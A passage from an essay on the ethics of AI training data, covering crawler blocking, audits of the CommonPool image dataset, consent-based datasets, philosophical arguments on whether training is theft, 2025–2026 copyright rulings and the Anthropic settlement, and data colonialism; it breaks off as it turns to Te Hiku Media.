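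Blocking has continued to grow. In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti fetched robots.txt from the million most visited websites and found that 10.6% completely blocked OpenAI's training crawler, while 4.0% completely blocked Google's search crawler. Among the top thousand sites, 25.2% blocked OpenAI's training crawler. The "noai" tag appeared on fewer than 0.2% of sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti counted sites and Longpre and colleagues counted text, so their figures can't be combined into one trend.

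The sources a developer would most want are the most likely to block AI crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked 3,668 news outlets and found that 55.4% of those rated high for factual reporting blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports that 60.0% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler in May 2025, against 9.1% of misinformation sites.

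A developer that respects refusals may end up with lower-quality news in its training data. The effect on overall quality is less clear. In FineWeb, a cleaned collection of text from Common Crawl, the share of text from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26% between the 2020 and 2025 releases, but the share that an automatic rating model scored as educational rose slightly. Developers can also pay for access to good newspapers, as OpenAI has done, so the loss of quality is a weak excuse for ignoring refusals.

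### CommonPool

The most detailed audit of refusals examined CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion image links with captions, taken from Common Crawl's archives for 2014 to 2022. CommonPool overlaps heavily with LAION-5B, the list of links used to train Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. It contains no images, so anyone training on it must scrape them again from the original addresses. It has been downloaded more than two million times.

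*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of ownership or refusal in CommonPool. It used two random subsets released by CommonPool's makers, of 12.8 million and 128 million samples, and kept only the samples with English captions.

They first searched for copyright notices, such as the © sign, in the captions and in any text visible in the images. They also checked the copyright field in each image's metadata. In the larger subset, 1.22 million samples had at least one of these, or about 2.6% of the English images they could still download. That rate implies about 122 million in the whole dataset. Nearly nine-tenths came from the metadata, so someone looking only at the pictures would have missed most of them. The estimate doesn't show how many images are under copyright, because copyright protects a photograph whether or not it carries a notice.

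Next they labelled 955 random images by hand and found watermarks on 106, or 11.1%. Given the sample size, the true share is probably between 9% and 13%, which would mean more than a billion images in the full dataset. One of their four watermark detectors had scored 97 out of 100 on a standard test set, on a measure that combines false alarms with misses. It scored 47 on the CommonPool images, largely because it flagged ordinary text as watermarks.

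LAION-5B comes with a watermark score for each image, which developers can use to filter out watermarked images. Lee and colleagues checked the scores against 1,308 images they had labelled themselves. At the usual threshold, the filter would miss about half of the watermarked images, and two-thirds of the images it removed would have no watermark.

Two of the researchers read the terms of service of the 50 web domains that supplied the most images. About 60% of the images from these domains came from ones that prohibit scraping. Since the 50 domains account for only about 45% of the English samples, those images make up roughly 27% of the English samples. They did not examine the other domains. CommonPool also records the address of the image file but not the page on which it appeared. Many image files sit on rented servers, such as Amazon's, and Amazon's terms don't show what the website's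 owner wanted.

Many owners object to AI in particular, as their robots.txt files show. Of the images whose host's file mentioned OpenAI's crawler, 93% were on hosts that blocked it completely. No file that mentioned Google's image crawler blocked it completely. These refusals have little effect on people who download CommonPool, because the download tool does not check robots.txt or identify itself by any of the blocked names. Many of the owners probably refused after Common Crawl had already archived their pages, but new scrapers keep following the published links to their sites, so it is very hard for an owner to withdraw.

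### Passports and résumés

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) searched the smaller subset for personal information. Software flagged possible cases, which the researchers checked by eye. They found credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and children's birth certificates.

The researchers' most careful estimate was for résumés. A keyword search of a subset of CommonPool produced 3,634 downloadable images, and 805 of them showed legible résumés or cover letters that did not look fake. For 168 of these, the researchers found a LinkedIn profile or other page that matched the document on at least three details, such as a job title and a university. The subset is a thousandth of CommonPool, so the whole should contain at least 136,000 such documents. Some disclosed a disability or the results of a background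 check, and some gave the birth dates of the applicant's children.

Many applicants presumably put their résumés online for strangers to read, but they did so to find work, and most of the documents whose upload could be dated went online before 2022, when few people had heard of image generators. The people in the documents had not always uploaded them. Hong and colleagues traced one social security number to a military document that a social media user, apparently its owner, had posted. CommonPool's copy came from a different image site, so deleting the original post would not have removed that copy.

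CommonPool's makers tried to protect people by automatically blurring faces. To test this, Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 random images and manually checked the images on which the two detectors disagreed. They found 854 images of people in which the original detector had missed every face, which suggests at least 100 million such images in the full dataset. Most of the missed faces were tiny, which lowers the number of people at risk of being recognised.

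People who find themselves in such a dataset may get little help. When someone discovered their medical records through LAION-5B and asked to have them removed, one of the dataset's makers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, since LAION only provided links.

### Undisclosed training sets

Researchers could do this work because CommonPool is public. Its makers had warned that it was "highly likely" to contain sensitive data and had intended it for academic research. Commercial developers often do not disclose what they train on, and outsiders cannot tell whether any well-known product used CommonPool. The percentages above therefore do not apply to the models behind ChatGPT or Claude. The developers of those models scrape much of the same web, so they have probably collected similar documents. They may filter out such documents more thoroughly than CommonPool's makers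 did, or they may have added worse material from sources that no public dataset includes.

Google has not released JFT-300M, a dataset of 300 million images, although several prominent papers describe models trained on it. Prabhu and Birhane could only examine Open Images, a related public collection. They found photos of children taken from the photo site Flickr without consent, and inferred that JFT-300M has similar problems. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody outside Google can check it.

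Even a complete audit of a dataset would not show what a model has memorised. A passport that appears once among billions of images may leave no recoverable trace in the model, but a developer's filters may miss a picture that appears hundreds of times.

Audits may also encourage secrecy, since a developer that publishes its data invites criticism and perhaps lawsuits. *Multimodal datasets*, an audit of a LAION dataset, calls closing datasets after such work "often a step backwards". LAION-5B had a better outcome. Its makers took it offline in December 2023 after a researcher found images of child sexual abuse among its links, and released a version without the detected links in August 2024. If a private dataset contained the same images, its owner would have to find them without outside help.

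### Collections built on permission

A few groups have built collections from material that people agreed to provide or had licensed for reuse. Sony AI published the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in *Nature* in November 2025. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Sony obtained consent from the people pictured, paid them and lets them withdraw. Participants supplied labels such as ancestry themselves, so nobody else had to guess them.

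Collecting images with consent is expensive, because someone has to recruit each person, explain the terms and keep records in case anyone withdraws. CommonPool has more than a million times as many images as FHIBE. Sony made FHIBE to test whether image systems work equally well for different groups of people, which takes far fewer images than training a general model, so there is no FHIBE-trained model to compare with models trained on other datasets. A company can use FHIBE to test a system it trained on scraped faces, but the people whose faces it scraped have still not consented.

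Nikhil Kandpal, Brian Lester and colleagues released the Common Pile (no relation to CommonPool) in June 2025. It contains eight terabytes of text, enough to train a language model, from 30 sources, all in the public domain or under licences that let anyone reuse it for any purpose. The main extra work is checking licences, since people sometimes attach a free licence to work that isn't theirs. The team trained two models, each with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Both performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size, which were trained with similar amounts of computing. This is good evidence that openly licensed text can produce a useful model, but those Llama models date from 2023, and the best systems were already far ahead of them when the Common Pile appeared.

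An author who chooses an open licence has agreed to more reuse than someone who only posts online. But many authors chose one before generative AI existed, and many of the licences require credit, which chatbots rarely give to the thousands of writers whose work contributes to an answer. An author's licence also does not give consent on behalf of the people the text is about.

Universities in Rotterdam and Britain developed the SHARE models for the social sciences and humanities. Gonçalves, de Jager and colleagues (*SHARE*, 2026) trained them on Wikipedia, old books from Project Gutenberg and academic papers. Training the smaller model, which has four billion parameters, took 656 hours on eight specialised chips. The larger model, which has 14 billion, was 15% trained in April 2026, after about 167 hours on eight chips and 225 hours on twenty newer ones. Research grants provided the computing,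 and the amount was tiny by commercial developers' standards.

The team removed a word such as "positive" or "negative" from 275 recent abstracts and had each model choose between the alternatives. After a correction for guessing the more common word, the larger SHARE model got 79.6% right. Microsoft's Phi-4, which has the same design and about 100 times as much training text, got 81.8%. The gap is about six questions, too few to show that either model is better. However, the test suits SHARE because it covers only the fields SHARE was trained on. Phi-4 was still better at predicting the full text of abstracts, even in the humanities.

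Gonçalves and colleagues also built an interface that highlights words in a scholar's draft that the model rates as unlikely, which may point to a mistake or an original idea. The interface generates no text, so it is unlikely to reproduce anyone's work. They chose this design partly out of respect for the authors and publishers whose work the model was trained on.

SHARE relies less on permission than its design might suggest. The team reached agreements with publishers and authors, such as the Open Humanities Press, for only a small part of the academic papers. Most of the papers came from two large existing collections of open-access research. Scholars who publish open access want people to read their work, and many might be glad to help build a tool for their field. But the people these scholars interviewed agreed only to take part in a particular study, and a publisher cannot extend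 that consent for them.

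## Is training on creative work without permission theft?

Most of what developers scrape is somebody's work, and many illustrators, novelists and musicians call training on it without permission theft. Some mean that training infringes copyright. Others mean that creators have a moral right to decide whether anyone trains on their work, whatever the law allows. A third complaint, about labour, is that developers profit from creators' effort on unfair terms and may then put them out of business.

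In ordinary cases, some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose an illustrator sold all the rights in her drawings to a picture agency in 2009 for a flat fee, and the agency now licenses them to an AI developer. The developer has the owner's permission and doesn't infringe copyright, but the illustrator earns nothing from a product that may replace her. A student who photocopies a whole textbook may well infringe copyright, but hardly threatens anyone's livelihood. So a court ruling on whether training is lawful doesn't settle whether developers have treated creators fairly or whether creators have a moral right to forbid it.

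### Goetze's argument from labour

Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, asks which sense of "theft" fits image generators such as Midjourney. An art heist removes a painting from its owner, which scraping doesn't do. Plagiarism takes the credit for someone else's work, and image generators do sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly, but Goetze considers this too uncommon to be the main complaint. Imitation of style is more widespread. Users of Stable Diffusion found that they got better fantasy scenes by adding the name of the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski to their prompts, and its maker disabled this only after he objected in public. But human artists imitate each other too. Goetze settles on theft of labour, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

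1. People own themselves, and therefore own their labour.
2. Someone who works on materials that are free for anyone to use owns the result.
3. Artists make their works from such materials, including ideas, techniques and older works in the public domain.
4. So artists own their works.
5. Using what someone owns, without the consent that the use requires, is theft.
6. Training an image generator requires the artists' consent, and developers did not get it.
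7. Therefore, training image generators on those works is theft.

The first two premises come from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who held that people come to own what they make by mixing their labour with unowned natural resources. Goetze compares the AI developer to a baker who makes a cake from stolen grain. The baker has no right to the cake, even though he worked to make it.

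Goetze sets aside a well-known difficulty with Locke's theory. Robert Nozick asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has merely wasted the juice. This is less of a problem for art than for land, since a painter adds nearly everything that makes a painting valuable. The larger problem is that owning something does not settle which uses the owner may forbid. A novelist owns her novel but cannot stop a reviewer from quoting it to mock it, or a reader from learning how to write dialogue from it. So even if artists own their works, the argument depends on whether training is a use that requires their consent.

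### Copying leaves the owner with the original

If theft means depriving people of what they own, training on creative work without permission is not theft. A farmer whose grain is stolen can no longer eat or sell it, but an illustrator whose drawing is scraped still has the drawing and can still sell prints.

Goetze accepts that the artist keeps the work but denies that theft always deprives its victim of something. On this view, all thefts involve using something without the consent of the person who has a claim to it. Goetze borrows the example of secretly copying someone's notes, which seems wrong even though the owner keeps them. Whether to call that theft is partly a question of definition. In the late 1970s an English court held that a student who had obtained an exam paper in advance, intending to read it and put it back, had not stolen the information on it, though most people would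 still think he had done something wrong.

But notes and exam papers are private, whereas artists post pictures for strangers to see. Goetze's answer, which resembles contextual integrity, is that artists share work under a norm that lets others look at it, learn from it and be inspired by it. No such norm covers mass copying to build an image generator, so developers needed to ask artists for permission.

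This reply is somewhat persuasive, especially for pictures that artists posted before they had heard of image generators. But it assumes that a new use is forbidden until a norm permits it, which is doubtful. Scholars counted words across thousands of scanned novels without a norm that permitted it, and few creators now regard that, or web search, as theft. Image generators differ because they compete with artists, but if that is the objection, the lack of permission matters much less.

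Goetze also objects to the competition, drawing on John Rawls's principle that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off. Image generators take income from artists, many of whom earn little, and pass it to large technology companies. Goetze thinks the injustice would persist even if developers paid royalties, because the generators work so fast and on such a scale. That may be right, but this injustice is separate from theft. Living illustrators would also lose some commissions, though perhaps fewer, to a generator trained only on pictures by artists who died a century ago, and its developer would have taken nothing from those illustrators.

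### The comparison with human artists

Human artists also learn from other people's work without asking. If that is acceptable, critics of training need to explain why it is wrong for a developer to do the same with software, and Shoemaker's *Is AI Art Theft?* (2024) argues that they can't.

Shoemaker imagines a digital artist, David Davidson, whose fans have begun making pictures in his style with Midjourney. Davidson is losing commissions, Midjourney is profiting from a style and an audience he spent years building, and he can no longer control what people depict in that style. Shoemaker takes these complaints seriously but denies that any of them amounts to theft.

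Weavers lost work to machines when power looms arrived. Such a loss may call for help, but the loom's owner had not stolen from them. Other artists also profit from Davidson's efforts whenever they learn from him. A right broad enough to stop every such use would resemble a patent, which lets an inventor forbid others to make, use or sell an invention. Patents are hard to get because the invention must be new, useful and not obvious, whereas copyright arises as soon as someone creates an original work. If every sketch gave its maker the powers of a patent, painters would owe fees to everyone who had influenced them. Shoemaker expects that most struggling artists would pay the dominant media companies more in fees than they received.

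The complaint about style fits a different theory of copyright, which Shoemaker traces to Kant. On this theory, publishing a book without permission makes its author speak against his will. But training does not show the work to an audience, and a picture in Davidson's style is not his speech unless someone passes it off as his.

A law could instead forbid AI training alone and leave human learning untouched. Shoemaker finds this arbitrary, because the complaint about free-riding applies equally to human artists, and points out that people who want cheap pictures would be worse off. In *The AI Copyright Trap* (2025), Carys Craig rejects the ideas that if something has value, someone must have a property right in it, and that unauthorised copying is wrong in itself. She warns that stronger copyright would satisfy a few powerful stakeholders at the expense of more vulnerable people.

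Shoemaker's case is weakest where it relies on the claim that image generation involves no copying. Shoemaker compares a model to a notebook in which a visitor to the Louvre has recorded the heights, materials and curves of the sculptures. This fairly describes most of what a finished model contains, but not all of it. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered near-identical copies of about a hundred training images from Stable Diffusion, after testing 350,000 of the images that appeared most often in its training data. The comparison also omits that the developer first copies every work in full to train the model. An art student may keep downloaded pictures too, but she can learn from a painting just by looking at it.

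### Could creators restrict machines but not people?

The philosopher James McIntyre looks for a principle that would do this in *The Right to Restrict AI Training* (2026). Bozenhard summarises McIntyre's two arguments and criticises the second in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (2026).

McIntyre first supposes that creators have a patent-like right over the use of their work. When a person learns from a painting, that right conflicts with the person's freedom of thought, which usually outweighs it. An AI model has no moral status and therefore no freedom of thought, so nothing outweighs the creator's right. This would answer the charge that treating human learning and AI training differently is arbitrary, but McIntyre ultimately doubts that creators have such an extensive right.

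Another weakness of the argument is that a ban on training restricts the people who build and use a model, and they do have freedom of thought. Similarly, a telescope has no right to see, but a ban on telescopes would still need to be justified to astronomers. McIntyre could reply that freedom of thought does not include the freedom to use any machine one likes. That seems right, but the dispute would then be about how much access to a particular tool matters.

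His second argument rests on an owner's right to set conditions of entry, not on a right over learning. An art gallery may let visitors look at the paintings but forbid photographs. In the same way, the owner of a website may admit human readers but forbid crawlers that collect training data. On this view, breaking the owner's conditions is wrong even though the artist still has the original. The argument also gives moral weight to the refusals that site owners already express in robots.txt files and terms of service.

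Bozenhard objects that it gives the right to the wrong people. Few artists own the sites where their work appears. McIntyre says that creators can sometimes bargain with proprietors for protection, but Bozenhard replies that only the famous have that leverage over a prestigious gallery, and the same is true of a large platform. Meta trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to refuse. An illustrator there who finds her customers on Instagram has to accept this or give up her audience.

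The gallery argument also does not cover a work outside the gallery, such as a drawing that a fan has reposted elsewhere. It does not cover a developer that buys a paperback and scans it either, because the developer has not entered anyone's premises.

Bozenhard's alternative is "inspirational responsibility", creators' responsibility for how they use other people's work. It is partly moral, covering matters such as giving credit, and partly aesthetic, concerning whether they have made something worthwhile. We can blame a plagiarist and praise James Joyce for what he did with Homer in *Ulysses*. We can also ask human artists to justify their borrowing. An AI model isn't a person, so it cannot deserve blame or give reasons of its own. Bozenhard argues that creative life depends on this responsibility and that this justifies restricting AI training but not human learning.

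The difference is real, but it is unclear whether it justifies a restriction. A photocopier can't be responsible for anything either, so we hold its user responsible. Someone who asks Midjourney for a picture in Davidson's style and sells it can be held responsible for that choice, and so can the developer who included his work in the training data. Bozenhard replies that responsibility may then be spread across too many people. But hundreds of people work on a feature film, and audiences still know whom to blame for a stolen plot. Bozenhard also acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out what property right would follow from inspirational responsibility.

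None of these arguments establishes a general moral right to forbid training. The case for such a right is stronger where the owner had clearly refused or the developer used a pirated copy, because the developer then did something wrong before training began. The complaint about labour doesn't depend on a property right. If a few companies gain enormously from millions of people's work while some of those people lose their income, that may be unjust in the way an unfair tax system is. Taxes or public funding for the arts, which Shoemaker favours, may do more to correct it than copyright.

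### Copyright law in late 2026

*Market Design for AI* (2026) separates whether training infringes copyright from whether a model's output does. A chatbot that recites a song may infringe even if training on the song was lawful. Most of the uncertainty concerns training.

In the United States, the answer usually depends on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without a licence. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the kind of work, how much of it the defendant copied and the effect on the market for the work. A "transformative" use, meaning one that serves a new purpose, is more likely to qualify. As of 5 November 2026, US courts had not settled whether training qualifies as fair use, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026).

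Two federal judges in California ruled on book authors' claims in the same week of June 2025 and disagreed about whether training AI is comparable to teaching people. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup found that training on books was fair use. He likened the authors' argument that Claude would produce competing books to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria called that comparison inapt, because a chatbot lets one person generate countless competing works. He still ruled for Meta, since the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stresses that both decisions depended on the facts before the court.

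Chhabria's theory of harm is called market dilution. Under this theory, a flood of machine-written romances could hurt a romance novelist even if none of them copies her plots or sentences. The US Copyright Office had taken a similar view that May. Geddes (2026) explains in *The New Art Forgers* that this would be a large change because, since the mid-nineteenth century, infringement has depended on "substantial similarity" between two works. Opponents reply that copyright has never protected authors from rivals who write in the same genre.

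The first appeal court to rule on AI training found against the developer. Ross Intelligence had used thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database, to train a competing legal search engine. The trial judge held that this use was not transformative. He also counted harm to a potential market for AI training data against Ross, whether or not Thomson Reuters had used the headnotes to train its own tools, as Ballard Spahr (2025) reported. The Third Circuit upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Ross's product found existing court opinions and wrote nothing new. The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expect to test their reasoning in such cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ.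 AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, which means analysing it by computer, unless the owner has opted out by reserving that right. For works online, the reservation must be machine-readable. Research organisations may mine works for scientific purposes even if the owner objects. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting reservations and to publish a summary of their training data.

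German courts have ruled both for and against copyright holders. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, and that the exception for text and data mining did not cover memorisation. A month later the Hamburg appeal court ruled against a photographer who had sued LAION, partly because the picture agency's terms refused permission in a form that was not machine-readable by 2021 standards. A Hungarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether training a chatbot counts as copying.

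Some authors now print a refusal of AI training in their books. *Don't train your model on my novel* found such statements on the copyright pages of a sizeable minority of recent books, both self-published and traditionally published. They typically also say that no generative AI was used to write the text. The study concludes that the statements probably lack legal force but could help authors to act together. *Why training AI can't be IP theft* (giovanh, 2025) quotes Penguin Random House's version, which cites the EU's opt-out rule. This notice may work better in the EU than elsewhere, because the directive requires refusals to be machine-readable only for works that are publicly available online. Whatever the notice's legal force, a developer cannot say that an author who printed it accepted training by staying silent.

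The United Kingdom's copyright exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research. Companies therefore seem to need licences to train there, although the Tony Blair Institute's *Rebooting Copyright* describes the application of UK law to training as contested. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court held that Stable Diffusion was not itself an "infringing copy", since the model did not store Getty's pictures. Getty obtained permission to appeal. If the ruling stands, a developer can train abroad and sell the model in Britain. Shemtov (2026), in *Against Extraterritorial Reach*, opposes closing this gap, arguing that rules for overseas training would discourage investment and limit access to advanced AI.

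In December 2024, the British government proposed an opt-out rule like the EU's. The Synthetic Media Research Network's *Response to the Intellectual Property Office consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said such a scheme would need a central, easy-to-use way for creators to opt out. Ministers backed away from the proposal after musicians and writers protested.

### What one book received from Anthropic

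Alsup's ruling had a second part. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate websites and kept them in a central library, and he held that fair use did not excuse this. Facing a trial over damages, the company settled. A federal judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026 to a payment of $1.5 billion covering more than 482,000 books, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The sum for each book is:

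$1,500,000,000 ÷ 482,000 ≈ $3,110

Every 10% of the settlement that goes to lawyers' fees reduces the payment per book by about $311. If an author and a publisher split the payment for a book equally, each gets about $1,555 before fees. Authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books by the time the judge approved the settlement. The judge rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' share too large, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

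The settlement's $3,110 per book is about four times the $750 minimum in damages that US law normally sets for each infringed work. The maximum for wilful infringement is $150,000 per work, which would have come to more than $72 billion for all the books covered. The owners of many other pirated books received nothing, because the settlement covered only books whose copyright was registered in time.

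The payment compensates owners for piracy, not for the use of their work in training. Anthropic had also bought printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them, and Alsup found that lawful. Under his ruling, a developer can train on a novel for the price of one copy, and the novelist gets nothing if that copy is second-hand. The payment therefore does little to address the larger complaint that developers profit from creators' labour without paying for it.

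### Learnright and the freedom to learn

Copyright is a bundle of separate rights, including the rights to copy, adapt and perform a work. In *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, Frank Pasquale, Thomas Malone and Andrew Ting propose adding a "learnright", which would let copyright holders decide whether developers may train AI on their work. A developer would need a licence even if it had bought a copy of the work. Pasquale and his co-authors argue that this protection is appropriate for systems that can process vast amounts of material, and that existing law does not protect creators enough. For example, a chatbot can paraphrase a news story without infringing copyright, and the newspaper loses advertising revenue from readers who no longer visit its site.

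A learnright would bypass the dispute over fair use. It would also answer the objection that copyright was never meant to cover learning, since legislators would be creating a new right. Its supporters need only show that the rule would have good results, such as keeping journalism profitable, and not that creators always had a moral right to forbid training. But giovanh doubts that learning can be separated from viewing, and fears a right that would let people see a work while forbidding them to use it in making anything new. A statute could avoid this by covering only machine training, though legislators would have to decide how to treat an artist who trains a small model on her favourite painters.

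Perault (2026) takes the opposite position in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, arguing that anyone with lawful access to information should be free to read it, analyse it and build on it, with or without AI. Perault was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and would benefit from free training data. The principle is attractive when applied to people, but extending it to commercial training assumes that a company copying millions of works is doing the same thing as a reader, which Chhabria denied.

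Perault's more practical argument is that licensing would hurt start-ups and concentrate the market. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) makes a similar case and cites Ross, which tried to license Westlaw's material before training on it. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, had little reason to help a competitor. Copyhype, a copyright law blog, replies that AI companies pay their engineers, chip suppliers and power companies, and nobody calls those payments a threat to competition. That is a good answer to the suggestion that creators should work for free to keep the market open, but it doesn't address an owner who refuses to license to rivals at any price. A rule requiring payment but not permission could prevent such refusals.

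Payment might still disappoint most creators. If developers paid $1.5 billion, the amount of the Anthropic settlement, for the more than five billion images listed in LAION-5B, each image would earn less than 30 cents. A photographer with 500 pictures would receive under $150, while an agency with 50 million could collect nearly $15 million.

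## Extraction and data colonialism

Even if developers paid every copyright holder, many people who contribute to AI would receive nothing. Wikipedia's volunteers have given everyone permission to reuse their articles, and nobody holds the copyright in a language or in the habits of a chatbot's users. Critics often call this extraction, which means taking value from people or places on terms that return little to them, and some add that it continues colonialism.

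### Extraction without theft

Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reuse its articles, even for profit, provided they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms. *Mining the commons*, published in Internet Policy Review, calls mass scraping of the site legal but unethical, because companies use volunteers' edits to train closed models and give nothing of value back. If that is right, the scraping is extraction but not theft, since the editors gave permission and still have their encyclopedia.

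Extraction can also happen with consent. A town may agree to a mine that sends its profits abroad and pollutes the river, because nobody made a better offer. Using data without consent, in turn, is not always extractive. If a hospital trained a diagnostic model on its patients' records without asking, and then treated those patients better because of it, they could object to the lack of consent but could hardly call it extraction.

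Exploitation happens between the parties to a transaction, such as an employer and a worker who has no other job to go to. Extraction can happen without a transaction, since most Wikipedia editors, for example, have never dealt with the AI developers who use their work. The resulting loss may fall on a group or a place even if no individual would notice it.

The word "little" in the definition is vague. A volunteer who once corrected a date has probably had more value from free chatbots than the edit was worth, but editors as a group may have received far less than they gave. Vincent, in *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI*, describes AI services as "subsidized club goods", meaning that companies control access but charge less than the service costs. He accepts that these services return some value, since coding tools fix bugs in shared software, but calls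 the situation precarious. A company can end the subsidy at any time and still keep the model.

### Three accounts of AI as colonial

In 2016 the geographer Jim Thatcher and colleagues proposed "data colonialism" as a metaphor. The media scholars Couldry and Mejias (2018) used the term literally in *Data colonialism*. They argued that the wealth European powers gained by seizing land, resources and labour made industrial capitalism possible, and that companies are now seizing human life itself by turning more and more of it into data for profit. In their view, this may likewise prepare a new stage of capitalism.

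In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, Couldry and Mejias (2022) argue that colonialism has continued more as an outlook than as a set of methods, an outlook in which a few people regard the world's resources as theirs to take and present their own view of the world as universal reason. They think data colonialism can happen anywhere because human life is everywhere, although the consequences are worse in places that earlier colonialism damaged. They name China as a second centre of data colonialism alongside the West.

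*Atlas of AI* (Crawford, 2021) treats AI as an industry that consumes minerals, energy and labour as well as data. Crawford finds colonial precedents for the way people justify taking data. Slogans such as "data is the new oil" make personal records sound like a natural deposit ready for refining, and colonial powers described the resources they wanted in similar terms. She also compares the labels in training sets to the categories empires used to sort the peoples they conquered.

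Much of Crawford's argument about data concerns the commons, the resources that people share. A collection of public photographs may stay public, but the company that trains on it owns the resulting model, which holds most of the value. She calls this "privatization by stealth". The phrase describes well what happens when a company trains a closed model on Wikipedia, and it doesn't depend on any comparison with empire.

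In *Artificial intelligence colonialism*, the political scientist Salvador Santino Regilme argues that AI concentrates wealth in an elite mainly in the Global North, while people in the Global South do insecure, badly paid work and live with the damage from mines and data centres. He sees this regional divide as the continuity with colonialism. His conference paper *AI Colonialism* (2025) names India, Kenya and the Philippines among the places where companies send data labelling.

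This version is the closest to what most people mean by colonialism, and the easiest to check. The claim about labour has a good deal of support, as the evidence on pay will show, but the claim about data centres has less. According to the International Energy Agency, the United States and Europe accounted for about 60% of the electricity that data centres used in 2024. A single data centre can still strain the water supply of a dry region, but most of the burden falls on richer countries.

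The three accounts can also disagree about the same case. If a company trains a model on a Texan's holiday photos, Couldry and Mejias can call that colonial, but Regilme's argument doesn't apply. E-International Relations' *Between Knowledge and Value* objects that a theory broad enough to cover everyone with a phone can lose sight of the parts of colonialism that went beyond appropriation. It argues that colonies were also testing grounds for techniques of government, and that the racial hierarchies they created still affect who bears the risks of new technology, as when aid agencies try out biometric identification on refugees.

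### Does the comparison hold?

"Land grab" is a poor description of scraping, since people keep what they posted. Couldry and Mejias would reply that the appropriation also gives companies power over how people live, and that a person can lose control over their life without losing any files.

Cheap copying may help explain the extraction. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that because information costs almost nothing to copy, competition pushes its price towards zero. Most of the value then goes to whoever can gather and process it on a large scale, and the people who produce it have little reason to continue.

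Copying can also harm the source indirectly. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of scrapers. That October it reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year, and partly blamed AI answers that draw on its articles. Fewer visitors may mean fewer new editors and donors. These losses are real but much smaller than dispossession.

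Another objection is that people in poorer countries gain from AI. In 2024 a World Bank team in Edo State, Nigeria, offered secondary-school students six weeks of after-school lessons with a chatbot and a teacher. The students' test scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with a control group, which is a large effect for such a short programme. The control group had no extra lessons, however, so the gain can't be attributed to the chatbot alone. Okolo (2025) warns in *Balancing Global Majority AI Ambitions with Environmental Considerations* that optimism about AI and development obscures serious risks, including exploitative labour practices.

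Couldry and Mejias answer that colonisers also promised progress, science and even salvation, and that "AI for Social Good" belongs to this tradition. That history is a reason to check such promises, but it doesn't show that they are false, and any improvement in the students' English would still be real. A better reply is that a benefit does not make the terms fair. Nigeria could have the chatbot as well as a say in how companies use Nigerian data, or a share of what they earn from it. Still, the school can stop using the chatbot, while colonised people could rarely reject their rulers. Casilli, the sociologist who questioned the World Bank's count of gig workers, warned in 2017 that loose talk of colonialism treats formerly colonised countries as victims incapable of acting for themselves.

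The most serious objection to the term "data colonialism" is that it understates what colonialism was. Colonial powers killed and enslaved people on an enormous scale, which data scraping does not do. The communication scholars Segura and Waisbord therefore preferred "data extractivism" in 2019. Crawford calls "data colonialism" double-edged because it can hide the real and continuing harms of colonialism. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (2022) introduced a series on "AI colonialism" in countries such as South Africa and Venezuela, but even it cautions that saying the industry is repeating colonial violence would diminish past traumas.

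Couldry and Mejias accept that physical violence plays a smaller part today. They reply that colonial rule also worked through law, record-keeping and claims to superior knowledge, which increasingly replaced force, and that their theory draws attention to this history instead of hiding it. They are right about the history, but those laws worked because an army had already won or could return. A social media company has no army to use against users who leave. "Extraction" is therefore usually the better word for what AI developers do. "Colonial" is more informative when a particular colonial history explains why a company can take something or why losing control of it hurts.

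### Te Hiku Media and the Māori language

Colonial policy helped to make recordings of spoken Māori scarce. From 1867 New Zealand law promoted English as the language of instruction in state schools for Māori children, and for decades teachers punished pupils for speaking their own language. By the 1980s few children were growing up fluent in Māori.

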